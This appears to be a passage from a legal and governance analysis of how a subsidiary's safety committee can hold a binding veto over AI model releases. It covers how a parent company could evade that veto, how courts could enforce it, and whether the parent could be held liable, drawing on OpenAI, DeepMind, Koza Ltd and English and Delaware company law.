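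Before the restructuring, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen argued in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that the nonprofit's control had become a formality and that OpenAI had functioned as a for-profit company at least since that November. OpenAI has rejected similar criticism, insisting in a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general that it "is and will remain fully compliant with its legal obligations" (OpenAI, 2025). The two delays that Kolter described also count against the strongest form of Public Citizen's claim, that the nonprofit's control was only a formality.

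The committee is in a better position than the 2023 board in one respect, because refusing a single release threatens employees' jobs and shares much less than dismissing the chief executive does. Some employees would welcome a refusal. Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 of them signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. But a refusal that lasted for months, shortly before a stock market listing that would make many employees rich, could provoke a similar revolt. In 2023 the directors also gave the staff very little explanation, so Altman's supporters had little to argue against. The committee would do well to prepare written reasons that it can show employees on the day it refuses.

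### What the attorneys general can enforce

If the Foundation's board sided with Group against its own committee, only the attorneys general would be in a strong position to object. Members of the public generally can't sue to enforce a charity's duties. P, by contrast, is an ordinary foreign company that answers to its shareholders and has no equivalent supervisor.

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued both the Foundation and Group over the Hugging Face attack. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply to companies whether or not a charity controls them. Bonta wants court orders that would change how OpenAI operates, as well as penalties of $2,500 for each violation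 by each defendant. The penalties would be small for a company of OpenAI's size unless the court counted a very large number of violations, so the orders matter more.

OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It pointed to its published technical reports and the safeguards it had strengthened. No court had ruled on the allegations when IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* appeared.

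Bonta sued four months after the attack, which is quick for a lawsuit of this size but too slow to stop a release due in 14 days. An attorney general can ask a court for an urgent order, but only after learning that there is a release to stop. The memorandum entitles California to quarterly meetings with Group's senior staff and to notice of certain corporate changes. It does not require anyone to tell California that the committee has refused a release, or that Group has gone ahead anyway. This is the easiest flaw to fix, because the Foundation could promise to notify both states within 24 hours of any refusal and before anyone overrides it.

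More disclosure would help too. Group has to publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, and the first was due around the end of October 2026. In September, before any report had appeared, Not For Private Gain asked for the report to explain when the committee had used its powers and what staff the committee had. A stock market listing could lead to more disclosure. Bracy reported in July that OpenAI had filed its initial paperwork for one, and US securities rules generally require a company going public to file its important contracts. If the contract behind the approval right counts as one of them, investors and campaigners could at last read it.

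The committee's refusal probably binds Group. Assuming the contract contains what the memorandum promised, Group can't lawfully ignore it, and the Foundation can replace Group's directors in a day if they try to. The refusal is much less secure against the Foundation, because the Foundation's board can choose new committee members and the states would probably find out too late to prevent a release. The committee's authority over the parent therefore depends heavily on the good faith of directors who also run the subsidiary.

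P could set up an identical committee on its own board and give it the same written powers over S. But P's directors could dissolve that committee at their next meeting without having to notify any attorney general.

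## Closing the ways a parent can avoid the veto

A veto in S's charter stops S from doing certain things with its models, but it does not necessarily stop P. Without changing the veto, P could move the model to another company, merge S out of existence, or leave S short of money until the safety committee gives in. DeepMind's founders negotiated with Google for years to avoid this kind of outcome and largely failed.

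### What DeepMind negotiated and what it lost

Google bought DeepMind, a London company, for $600 million in January 2014. According to *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's 2019 article for The Economist's magazine 1843, the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. Under the agreement, an Ethics Board would control the core technology if DeepMind ever created artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could do intellectual tasks at least as well as a human.

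Nobody has published the agreement. Hodson's account of its terms comes from one anonymous person familiar with the deal, who thought it gave DeepMind solid legal backing. Another source told him that all three of DeepMind's founders sat on the board. DeepMind declined to answer detailed questions about the agreement. 9to5Google's *DeepMind will control any artificial general intelligence it creates, not Alphabet/Google* repeated Hodson's claims but did not independently confirm them.

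Even if Hodson's source was right, the agreement was weak. It applied only to AGI, so Google was free to use everything DeepMind built before AGI, and the two companies could have disagreed about whether AGI had arrived. If they were the only parties, Google could also have made DeepMind agree to cancel the agreement after the purchase.

Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 book *The Infinity Machine* describes a safety board that met once, at SpaceX in 2015, hosted by Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, a competitor, later that year. Mallaby spoke with Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. His book is therefore good evidence of what DeepMind's leaders wanted, but probably weaker evidence of Google's motives.

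DeepMind's leaders later sought an independent legal structure. One proposal in Mallaby's account was a nine-member board, with three seats each for DeepMind, Google and independent outsiders. Neither company could have outvoted the other without support from some of the outsiders. DeepMind's charter would still have needed to protect this arrangement against Google's votes as a shareholder.

In May 2021 Parmy Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal that Google had ended the talks. According to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind* (Singh, 2021), a summary of her article, DeepMind's leaders had suggested a partial spin-out and a legal structure that non-profit groups use. Instead, an ethics board staffed mostly with Google executives would review DeepMind's work. The founders had wanted nearly the reverse, arguing that no single company should control such powerful technology.

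Google had good reasons to refuse. In 2017 DeepMind spent £200 million on staff and lost £282 million, while it billed other companies in the group only £54 million. Google's owners would reasonably have asked why they should keep paying for technology that Google might not be allowed to use. An independent DeepMind would also have needed money from someone else, who might have been in more of a hurry than Google.

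In April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research team. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said that a single unit would make faster progress and build AI more safely. Jeremy Kahn argued in Fortune that the merger was good for Google but might not be good for everyone else. The merger also made the 2014 agreement much harder to apply, if it was still in force, because the two teams now built the models together and it would be difficult to say which technology was DeepMind's.

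### Who approves releases at Google DeepMind now

Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). Google's AGI Futures Council, made up of senior Google managers and directors of its parent, Alphabet, only makes recommendations. The Responsibility and Safety Council evaluates research and projects. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* describes it as an internal group co-chaired by two of the lab's executives.

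Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google may release a model that has reached one of the framework's capability levels only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. For the most dangerous levels, the reviewers must also have a safety case. The framework does not identify the governance function. It is presumably the Launch Review forum, but Google could give the job to another body without changing the text.

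The framework also lets Google skip the full capability assessment before giving a model to a small number of trusted testers, if the same unnamed function accepts the risk. This is sensible for a brief trial with ten vetted experts, but the framework sets no maximum number of testers.

Version 3.1 of the Frontier Safety Framework, published in April, was still the newest on Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page in late July 2026. It added a one-paragraph governance section about clearly allocated responsibilities and escalation procedures. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the section thin and objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement with little external accountability. That criticism is fair, because nothing in the published documents prevents Google's management from replacing the forum's members or overruling them, and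 the framework gives no outsider the right to enforce a refusal. Google can treat the forum's approval as advisory unless a law makes it binding.

The lab has also moved closer to its parent. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive and became chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations without the chief executive title and reports directly to Pichai. *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (Nolan, 2026) reported that several engineers feared the firewall between DeepMind and Google was breaking down. Google disputed this and said that DeepMind keeps its research autonomy.

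### Moving the model or the people who built it

Google had taken over part of DeepMind before the 2023 merger. In 2016 DeepMind set up a health division, and its co-founder Mustafa Suleyman promised that patient data would never be linked to Google accounts, products or services. In November 2018 DeepMind announced that Google's new health business would absorb the division. The division's partner hospitals had three days' notice.

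The division had a panel of independent reviewers. One of them, Mike Bracken, had resigned a year earlier because he feared that the panel was mainly window-dressing, according to Hodson's sources. The panel's head, Julian Huppert, disagreed, pointing out that members could criticize DeepMind openly. DeepMind said that the hospitals' contracts would move to Google only if the hospitals consented, which gave them a more useful power than the right to criticize.

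The model clause stops S from copying weights to P, but it does not help if P owns the weights. P may own them because groups often put all their intellectual property in one company, sometimes for tax reasons, and S may be only a contractor that builds models for P. S should therefore own the weights and the training code, and should also need the committee's consent before it sells or licenses them.

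Custody of model weights matters even more than ownership, partly because it is unsettled whether copyright protects them. Google's framework recommends security measures that prevent "unilateral access" to models that could substantially speed up AI research. But Google's AI lab uses Google's common security infrastructure, so these measures mainly protect it from thieves and rogue employees, rather than from Google. To protect its weights from P, S should keep them encrypted on servers that P's administrators can't access. H, the independent holder of S's special share, should have a second key that is required to export them.

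P could also take S's employees. If S transfers its research business to a sister company in England, the employees generally move with it automatically unless they object. P could instead hire them one at a time. Engineers who have trained a model once can probably train a similar one faster, and a sister company could save more time by distilling S's model, which means training a new model on its answers.

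S can't forbid its staff to change jobs, and English courts enforce only reasonable restrictions on where they work next. But P can promise to extend the veto to models built outside S. The promise should cover any model in the group that uses S's weights, code or outputs, and any model that a team made up mainly of S's former staff builds within a year of leaving S.

P could still build a dangerous model with its own staff and data. Only a group-wide promise covering every model above the computing limits would prevent this. If P has other AI laboratories, it is likely to refuse such a promise, because S's committee would become the safety authority for all of them. A promise limited to models derived from S's work is a reasonable compromise, but it leaves a gap that probably only legislation can close.

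### Releasing through a sister company or a partner

OpenAI and Microsoft once had a joint deployment safety board that was supposed to review new models before release. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested a version of its Bing search engine with GPT-4 in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used an OpenAI model. It later confirmed that small tests had used an early version of GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

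The basic facts are therefore well established, though it is unclear how many people used the early model or whether it harmed anyone. The tests did not require OpenAI to release anything, which showed that a review board can do little about a release if another company already has the model.

Microsoft was an investor in OpenAI and a licensee, not its parent, so a clause that mentioned only affiliates (companies under common control) would not have covered it. S's clause should cover anyone who gets the model through S or P, including customers and joint venture partners.

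Under the model clause, S needs consent before it gives anyone outside the company access, including sister companies. A sister company that the committee allows to test the model could still put it in a product. Each recipient should therefore sign an agreement with H that limits the recipient to the approved use. S should also run the model on its own servers and let recipients send requests to it, so that S can cut off any recipient that breaks the agreement.

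P might also have a sister company release a similar model first and then argue that S's model adds little risk. Reviewers at Google may consider what other public models can already do, although the framework's example refers to models from outside Google. S's committee should likewise compare S's model only with models from outside P's group.

### Merging, selling or closing S

A reorganisation can remove a veto without anyone amending it. In Delaware, a special share's right to vote on charter amendments may not apply if a merger eliminates the share. The Court of Chancery denied preferred stockholders a vote on such a merger in *Warner Communications v. Chris-Craft* (1989). But in *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld a class vote because the certificate covered changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise". The terms of H's share should include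 those words.

A parent can also use Section 253 of the General Corporation Law to absorb a subsidiary without the approval of the subsidiary's board, if the parent owns at least 90% of each class of stock entitled to vote on the merger. P can't use Section 253 if H's share is a separate class with a vote on mergers, because P owns none of that class.

In England, P is more likely to have S sell its business to a sister company, which normally needs only a board decision. S's articles should require H's consent for such a sale. P could also wind up S by special resolution while S is solvent, and the liquidator could then hand the weights to P as the main shareholder. By the reasoning in *Russell*, S probably can't give up its statutory power to wind itself up, so it would be safer to give H's share enough extra votes to defeat the resolution.

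Insolvency is harder to guard against. If P has lent S money and holds a floating charge over substantially all of S's assets, P can appoint an administrator without a court hearing once S defaults. The administrator could sell the weights to P's sister company. In the first eight weeks of the administration, such a sale needs either the creditors' approval or an independent opinion, but the opinion would be about whether the deal was reasonable, not whether the model was safe.

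S can't solve this with a clause that gives the weights to H on insolvency, because English courts can strike down terms that take assets from creditors in that way. It would be better for P to lend without security over the weights and promise not to demand repayment for a year after any refusal. Other creditors could still force S into insolvency, so H should hold its key from the start.

Requiring consent for every reorganisation would be excessive, since companies merge and move assets for many harmless reasons. S could reorganise without consent if the new company first adopted the model clause and issued H an identical share. Under this rule, Google could have merged DeepMind with Brain, but the combined laboratory would have inherited the safeguards.

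### Money and computing power

P can put pressure on the committee by cutting S's funding after a refusal. The refusal would remain valid, but S's staff might lose their jobs and would blame the committee. DeepMind could hardly have resisted such pressure in 2017, when its losses were five times what it billed to the rest of the group. Hodson thought that Hassabis had other sources of power in favourable publicity and his employees' loyalty, but these are less reliable than a contract. By August 2026 Hassabis had given up daily control, and several prominent researchers had left.

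A cut may also have an innocent explanation. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an engineer who said Google's usual answer to underperformance was "a huge reorg, a reallocation of compute and priorities". The engineer was talking about late products, not safety disputes. But if P cut S's computing power a week after a refusal, its reason would be difficult to prove.

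The counter-clause should therefore not depend on P's motive. For 12 months after a refusal, P would have to provide S with at least as much money and computing power each month as it did on average over the previous year, unless it made the same proportionate cut across the whole group. If S spends £30 million a month, P would have to provide £360 million over those 12 months, even if S had become a bad investment.

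A promise of £360 million is worth less if P is abroad and refuses to pay. P could deposit six months' funding, £180 million, with an independent agent in England. If the deposit earned nothing and P could otherwise earn 5% on the money, P would lose £9 million a year. H should be able to call on the deposit, because directors whom P appointed might not do so.

### Withholding information

The committee can ask for test results only if it knows about the test. Keach Hagey's 2025 book *The Optimist* recounts that an OpenAI director learned of the India tests from an employee, after a board meeting where nobody had mentioned them.

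S's safety lead should report directly to the committee. Management should receive a copy of the report but have no right to edit it first. The committee should also be able to see the records of training runs, of copies of the weights and of outside access. These records are a useful check on what managers tell the committee, because it is harder to hide thousands of processors running for a month than to leave a test out of a presentation.

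S's records don't show what sister companies do with a model after they receive it, so P should certify every month which companies have access to the model and for what purpose, and let an independent auditor check the certification. The auditor can withhold P's commercial secrets from the committee if they are irrelevant to safety. Employees anywhere in the group should be able to contact the committee without permission.

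### What P would have to sign

S's articles can't impose duties on P's other subsidiaries. P therefore has to sign a deed with H promising that its affiliates will comply, and have each affiliate that receives a model sign too. H's share must still carry its own votes on mergers and winding-up, in case P breaks its promises.

| How P avoids the veto | Warning sign | Counter-clause | Cost to P |
|---|---|---|---|
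| Moves the weights | P asks for a backup copy or for all intellectual property to be in one company | S owns the weights; H holds a second key | Separate servers, and possibly a higher tax bill |
| Moves the staff | A sister company recruits S's training team | Veto follows models derived from S's work | Committee reviews some of the group's other models |
| Releases through an affiliate or partner | A "test" has ordinary customers as users | Recipients sign with H; S runs the model and can cut access | Slower product launches and less control over the service |
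| Merges, sells or closes S | P forms a new company or calls in a loan | H votes on reorganisations unless the new company adopts the veto; P takes no security over the weights | Less freedom to reorganize, and larger losses if S fails |
| Cuts money or computing power | Funding changes from yearly to monthly | 12-month funding floor and a deposit | Up to £360 million in commitments, and about £9 million a year in lost interest |
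| Withholds information | The committee receives slides instead of test results | Direct reports, access to records and a monthly certificate | Audit fees and a greater risk of leaks |

P may find the whole package too expensive and accept only part of it. In that case, S should insist first on custody of the weights and H's vote on reorganisations. If either is missing, P could release the model within its 14 days, whereas a funding cut would probably take months to wear the committee down.

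## Enforcing the veto when it is ignored

Suppose the committee refuses the release and S's board schedules it for day 14 anyway. H, the independent holder of the special share, then has to persuade a court to stop the release. The remedies H can seek depend on which document S is about to breach.

| Veto in | Who may sue | For what | Does a release to an outsider stand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | H, as a shareholder | An injunction before the release | Usually, if the outsider acted in good faith |
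| Shareholder agreement | H, as a party | An injunction, specific performance or damages | Yes |
| Board policy | Nobody outside S | Nothing | Yes |

Directors who ignore a veto in the articles also breach their duty to follow S's constitution, but the claim for that breach belongs to S. H could bring it on S's behalf as a derivative claim. *Developments in Unfair Prejudice Litigation* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2022) explains that this needs a judge's permission. Any damages would go to S, and so indirectly to P. If the veto is in a shareholder agreement, H may also have a claim against a sister company or customer that knowingly persuades S to break the agreement. H should therefore send a copy of the agreement to likely recipients of the model.

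### When S has already promised the model to a customer

On day 3, S's directors sign a contract to give a bank access to the model on day 14. The bank has read S's articles and knows about the veto. The contract probably still binds S under section 40 of the *Companies Act 2006* (2006). The section protects a person who deals with a company in good faith by treating the directors' power to bind the company as free of any limit in its constitution, including limits in an agreement between its members. The bank has no duty to check for such limits, the court presumes its good faith, and knowing that the directors exceeded their powers does not by itself prove bad faith.

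The section preserves a member's right to sue to stop directors from exceeding their powers, but not when the act would fulfil a legal obligation the company has already taken on. Once S has signed with the bank, H can no longer use that right to prevent delivery. P could get S to sign such a contract to take that right away from H.

The model clause should therefore cover promises to release a model as well as the releases themselves. H's separate agreement with S also helps, because section 40 restricts claims that the directors exceeded their powers and arguably does not affect S's promise to H. A judge would then have to choose between S's obligations to H and its obligations to the bank. S can avoid the conflict by making every customer contract conditional on the committee's consent.

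Insiders get less protection, because section 41 lets S cancel the contract if the other party is a director of S or P, or a company in which such a director has a large stake (broadly, 20% or more). But S decides whether to cancel, and P controls S. A sister company outside that definition could try to rely on section 40, and H would have to prove that the sister company acted in bad faith. Evidence that P arranged the contract to defeat the veto would help.

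In Delaware, section 124 of the General Corporation Law similarly prevents a company from escaping a contract by arguing that it lacked the power to make it. However, if a stockholder sues and all the parties to the contract are part of the case, the court may stop the contract from being performed where that is fair, and award the parties compensation. It is uncertain whether a missing consent counts as a lack of power.

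### Unfair prejudice

In England, H can also petition the court under section 994, in the part of the Act headed *Protection of members against unfair prejudice* (2024), which lets a member petition if the company's affairs are being run in a way that unfairly harms members' interests. A petition can concern a proposed act, but St John's Chambers' *Unfair prejudice petitions and derivative actions* (2018) warns that a petition based only on fears about the future would be premature. A release date in the board's minutes should be enough to overcome that objection.

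Under section 996, the judge may make any order the judge thinks fit, including an order that the company not do something. The order need not be against a shareholder. *The flexible friend* (Lightman, 2017) cites a case in which the petitioner sought relief against a director who held no shares. H could therefore name the directors who voted for the release in the petition.

The remedy has other drawbacks for H. H has to show harm to its interests as a member, and a dangerous model mostly harms other people, so H should base the petition on the loss of its veto. Courts usually order the majority to buy the minority's shares, which would give P the special share. Petitions are also slow. In The National Archives' *Sean Ronnan & Anor v Richard Stansfield & Anor*, shareholders petitioned in December 2023, and in 2025 a judge was hearing an appeal about whether the petition was justified. H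 can't petition if S is incorporated abroad, according to No5 Chambers' *Shareholders rights and remedies under the Companies Act 2006* (2023). A direct claim for breach of the articles or the agreement is usually better.

### What a judge considers before stopping a release

An English judge hearing an urgent application applies the test in *American Cyanamid v Ethicon* (1975), which asks whether there is a serious issue to be tried, whether damages would be an adequate remedy, and which side would suffer more from a wrong decision. The judge leaves the question of who is right for trial. H has a good case on all three parts of the test. The refusal is in writing, H's loss would not be financial and so damages could not make up for it, and S can release the model later if it wins.

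To get an injunction, H must normally give an undertaking in damages, which is a promise to compensate S if the injunction turns out to have been wrong. If each day of delay costs S £1 million and the case takes 60 days, H could owe £60 million, which a small guarantee company cannot credibly promise to pay. A judge can accept a limited undertaking but may also refuse the injunction. S and P should therefore agree, when they create the veto, that H need never offer more than, say, £500,000. The judge would not have to follow that agreement but would probably give it weight.

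Delaware's Court of Chancery applies a similar test and can issue a temporary restraining order within a day or so. It normally requires security, which raises the same problem. The court is more willing than an English court to accept a clause in which the parties agree that a breach would cause irreparable harm, so if S is a Delaware company, H's agreement with it should include one.

Specific performance, an order to do what one has promised, works for simple acts such as casting a vote, but less well for continuing duties. In *Co-operative Insurance v Argyll Stores* (1997), the House of Lords refused to make a supermarket stay open as its lease required, partly because a court would have had to keep supervising the business. H will find it easier to stop a release than to make S keep monitoring a model properly for five years.

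### An English subsidiary against its Turkish parent

The law of the place of incorporation governs a company's internal rules. If S is incorporated in England, an English court can therefore decide what S's articles allow and issue an order restraining S and its directors, wherever P is based. Directors who disobey the order risk fines or prison for contempt of court. Anyone else within the court's jurisdiction who knows of the order and helps to break it, such as the company that hosts S's servers, also risks punishment for contempt.

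The dispute over Koza Ltd is close to the test case. Its parent, the Turkish mining company Koza Altin, put £60 million into the English subsidiary in 2014 and owns all its ordinary shares. After the Turkish authorities moved against his businesses, Hamdi Akin Ipek, the subsidiary's director, had it issue "A" shares to himself and his brother. The new articles purported to forbid any change to the articles or the board without the "A" shareholders' consent, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *Exclusive jurisdiction company law claims under Article 24(2) Brussels I*. Trustees appointed by a Turkish court to run the parent then tried to replace the subsidiary's board.

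They served notices on 19 July and 10 August 2016. The English court granted an interim injunction on 16 August, six days after the second notice and two days before Ipek and the subsidiary issued their claim form (UKSC Blog's *Case Comment* gives the dates). The High Court later confirmed that it had jurisdiction over the validity of the articles and the notices, as Maitland Chambers' *(1) Koza Ltd (2) Hamdi Akin Ipek v Mustafa Akcil* (2016) reports.

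The court did not let Ipek reject the trustees altogether. One Essex Court reports a first-instance ruling that the people running the parent had been validly appointed under the law of the place where it was incorporated. So if a foreign government installs new managers at P, S probably can't refuse to recognize them. It can only rely on its own articles.

The case also shows why a parent might fear such a share. Ipek's "A" share carried no economic rights, but it helped to keep the parent off the board for nearly a decade and through 25 court applications and hearings, according to Solicitors Journal's *Corporate deadlock and shareholder control in winding up applications*. In The National Archives' *Koza Altin İşletmeleri AŞ v Koza Ltd & Anor*, the judge refused the parent's request to wind up the subsidiary without a full trial. But in March 2020 the court barred Ipek from spending the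 subsidiary's money on his own investment vehicle's arbitration against Turkey, as the parent's solicitors, Mishcon de Reya, announced in *UK High Court Victory for Koza Altin in Ipek litigation* (2020). H's share is narrower than Ipek's, and nobody at H would profit from using it.

### A promise that only P has made

Some promises have to come from P, such as the funding floor or the promise to bind its affiliates. H can't enforce these through S's articles. If P breaks one, H needs a court in P's country, P's submission to the English courts, or an arbitral award. P can submit in advance through a jurisdiction clause, which also lets H serve English court papers abroad without permission. P can also submit by conduct, and in 2016 the High Court treated Koza Altin's counterclaim as a submission. But an English judgment against P is of little use if P has no assets in England and its home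 courts won't enforce it.

The Hague Judgments Convention (HCCH, *Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Judgments*, 2019) requires a court in a member state to enforce another member's judgment without reviewing the merits, if the case has one of the listed connections to the country that decided it. A non-exclusive written agreement to use that country's courts is one such connection. Exclusive agreements come under a separate 2005 convention, which bound 38 states and the EU in November 2025, according to Conflict of Laws (2025).

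The 2019 convention covers orders to act or refrain from acting as well as orders to pay (CMS Law-Now, *New Hague Judgments Convention adopted*, 2019). It excludes rulings on intellectual property and on the validity of decisions by a company's organs. H should therefore sue P for breaking a promise rather than seek a declaration that P's shareholder resolution was invalid. A court may also refuse enforcement that would infringe its country's security or sovereignty, and a government might well raise this objection in a case involving a leading AI company.

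The convention still has few members. It took effect for the UK on 1 July 2025 and already applied in the EU, except Denmark. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on the recognition and enforcement of foreign judgments* shows that the United States has signed but not ratified it, and does not list China.

Arbitration awards can be enforced in many more countries. The New York Convention of 1958 has 172 parties, according to *Contracting States*, and UNCITRAL (2026), the UN's trade law commission, includes China in the table it published in September. National courts must enforce a foreign award unless one of a few narrow exceptions applies. If P is Chinese or American, its deed with H should therefore provide for arbitration.

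Neither treaty helps H much before day 14. Under the Hague text, an interim measure is not a judgment. Arbitrators can order a party to keep things as they are until the tribunal decides, but ICCA, an international arbitration body, advises judges that such temporary orders are generally not awards under the New York Convention. Some courts disagree, and several US federal courts will enforce an interim award that finally settles a separate issue, according to International Arbitration. Timing is also a problem, because the International Chamber of Commerce gives its emergency arbitrators 15 days to decide. The deed should let H ask any court for urgent relief during the arbitration, including one in P's country. S is still H's best target for stopping the release itself.

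### Fourteen days' notice, then 24 hours

The timetable below is an estimate for an English S. It assumes that H has a lawyer on call and the money to pay them.

| Step | 14 days' notice | 24 hours' notice |
|---|---|---|
| Safety lead tells H of the planned release | Day 1 | Hour 0 |
| H asks S's directors for a written promise to wait | Day 2 | Hour 1 |
| H applies to the court with its evidence | Day 4 | Hour 6 |
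| Judge hears the application | Day 8 | Hour 10, by phone or video |
| H sends the order to S, its directors and its hosting company | Day 8 | Hour 12 |
| Planned release | Day 14 | Hour 24 |

With 14 days, H has nearly a week to spare if the court is busy or a document is missing. The injunction would usually last until trial, which could be months away. In *Plantation Wharf Management Limited & Ors v Vanessa Lillian Brady & Ors* (Rushton, 2025), a dispute about a company meeting in March reached judgment in November. H should ask for a faster trial, because a long delay would make a refusal look unreasonable even if it was right.

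With 24 hours, H can still get an order in time because the High Court has a judge on duty outside normal hours. But H must have its papers drafted beforehand, with only the model's name and the committee's reasons left to fill in. S will have had little or no chance to answer, so H has to tell the judge about anything that favours S, such as a reassuring test result. If H hides it, the judge can cancel the order at the next hearing, usually within a week or two. One unanswered phone call could leave H with too little time, and H will be too late to prevent the release if it first learns of it from the news.

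### Why the keys should be split

An order on day 15 could still make S switch off a model that ran only on S's own servers, but it could not recall published weights. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, someone posted them online for anyone to copy, and Meta's takedown requests did not get them back. Damages can't repair this either, because H has lost no money and the people whom the model might harm are not parties to H's contract.

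By blocking an export of the weights, H can prevent their publication until a judge can act. S can give H this power by splitting the encryption key with a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. In its simplest form, the key is the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder knows one other point on the line. Any two holders can combine their points to find the line and the key, but one point alone is useless because lines through it can cross the axis anywhere.

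S, H and an independent custodian would each hold one point. S and H combine theirs when the committee consents. The custodian may use its point only if a court orders it to, or if H no longer exists and its successor agrees, so losing H's point would not lock the model away permanently. If the model stays on S's servers, the public-facing machines can be set to load a new version only if both S and H have digitally signed it. Safety filters should not need H's signature, because the model clause lets S install them at once.

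An engineer with enough access could get around this arrangement by copying the model from the machine's memory, where it has to be decrypted to run, or by disabling the signature check. S needs hardware that hides running weights from its own administrators, and an alarm that alerts H to large outgoing transfers. A determined insider might still get the model out, but P could no longer do so with an ordinary board resolution.

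Split custody also means that H no longer has to obtain a court order before the release. Instead, S or P has to persuade a judge to make H or the custodian hand over a point. English judges are usually more cautious about ordering an irreversible act at an urgent hearing than about keeping things as they are. In the 24-hour case, the deadline would pass without a release even if H's lawyers did not respond.

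## Making the parent liable: veil-piercing and the parent's own duty of care

If S has no split keys, or someone gets around them, the model may be public before a judge can act. S may be unable to fully compensate the people the model harms. They could ask a court to pierce the corporate veil and make P pay what S owes, or they could sue P for its own negligence. Piercing seldom works against a parent that has merely controlled its subsidiary. The negligence claim is more promising, at least in England. The risk of either claim might make P hesitate before it overrides the safety committee.

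### England: evading an existing obligation

The main English case on corporate groups is the Court of Appeal's *Adams and Others v Cape Industries Plc. and Another* (1990). Cape was the English parent of a group that mined asbestos in South Africa and sold it in the United States. Americans with asbestos-related illnesses had won a default judgment in Texas and wanted to enforce it in England, so they had to show that Cape had been present in the United States. All Cape had there was a marketing subsidiary in Illinois, which it closed in 1978. A company owned by the subsidiary's former manager replaced it. The court inferred that Cape wanted, among other things, to reduce the risk of American judgments by any lawful means.

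The judges saw nothing unlawful in that. They held that a group may arrange its companies so that liability for future activities falls on one rather than another, a right they called "inherent in our corporate law". It did not matter that Cape limited the subsidiary's spending and set its policy, since parents commonly do both. The decision benefited Cape, which, according to a later judgment published by The National Archives, stayed solvent, unlike some other asbestos producers, partly because American claims did not affect it.

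In *Prest*, Lord Sumption distinguished concealment from evasion. If someone uses a company to hide who really did something, the court can find out the facts and apply the ordinary law to that person, without piercing anything. It pierces the veil only to defeat evasion. On the UK Supreme Court's test, a judge considering P would take these steps:

1. Decide whether P is already liable in its own right, for example under a contract or because S acted as its agent. If so, the judge should not pierce the veil.
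2. If not, decide whether P was under a legal obligation, liability or restriction that existed independently of S.
3. Decide whether P deliberately evaded it, or frustrated its enforcement, by interposing a company that it controls.
4. If so, pierce the veil only as far as necessary to remove the advantage that P or the company would otherwise gain.

An ordinary override fails at step 2, because any liability for injuries arises only after the release and belongs to S from the start.

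*Jones v Lipman* (1962) is one of the few cases that passed the test. Lipman agreed to sell a property, changed his mind, and transferred it to a company he had bought for the purpose. The judge ordered both Lipman and the company to convey the property to the buyers. H could use this case if P signed a deed not to release S's models without the committee's consent and then used a new company to release one, because P would be using the company to escape a promise it had already made. Without the deed, H would have nothing to enforce against P.

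Piercing the veil would not bind P to S's promises either. In *VTB Capital v Nutritek* (2013), the Supreme Court refused to treat the people who controlled a company as parties to its contract. So if only S had promised H to obey the committee, H could not use veil-piercing to enforce that promise against P.

Some of Lord Sumption's colleagues doubted whether every case fits his two categories, and the court did not need his analysis to decide the appeal. A future court might therefore find another exception. But he observed that judges had recognized the principle far more often than they had applied it, so the risk to P would be small.

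### The American tests

In *Bestfoods*, the US Supreme Court considered whether a parent company was liable for pollution from its subsidiary's chemical plant in Muskegon, Michigan. CPC International, which later renamed itself Bestfoods, had bought the business in 1965 through a new subsidiary, Ott Chemical, and the plant kept polluting the soil and groundwater. According to the opinion, the trial judge had held CPC liable based on little more than its ownership of all Ott's shares and its involvement in Ott's board. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reasoning. A court may pierce the corporate veil if a shareholder misuses the company for certain wrongful purposes, most notably fraud. The Supreme Court did not decide whether state or federal law supplies the detailed test in pollution cases.

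To be directly liable for operating the plant, the parent had to manage work specifically related to the pollution or make decisions about compliance with environmental law. Courts presume that people who hold posts at both companies act for the subsidiary when they deal with its business. The presumption weakens if they do something that benefits the parent but is plainly against the subsidiary's interests. It does not apply to someone who works only for the parent, as CPC's environmental director did.

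The Supreme Court sent the case back to the trial court to decide whether the director's activities were "eccentric under accepted norms of parental oversight". *US v. Bestfoods Postscript* (Cannon and Michaels, 2003) reports that he had asked Ott to keep him informed about pollution control problems and to copy him on correspondence. The trial court did not hold CPC liable for this. Evidently, a parent's safety staff can follow a subsidiary's problems closely without making the parent an operator.

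P could use the presumption by appointing six of its executives to S's board. If they vote for the release, a court will initially presume that they acted for S. P is at greater risk of liability if one of its executives who holds no post at S orders S's engineers to publish the weights. However, *Bestfoods* concerned a statute that makes operators of polluting facilities pay, so claimants would need an AI statute with a similar rule, or a claim in negligence.

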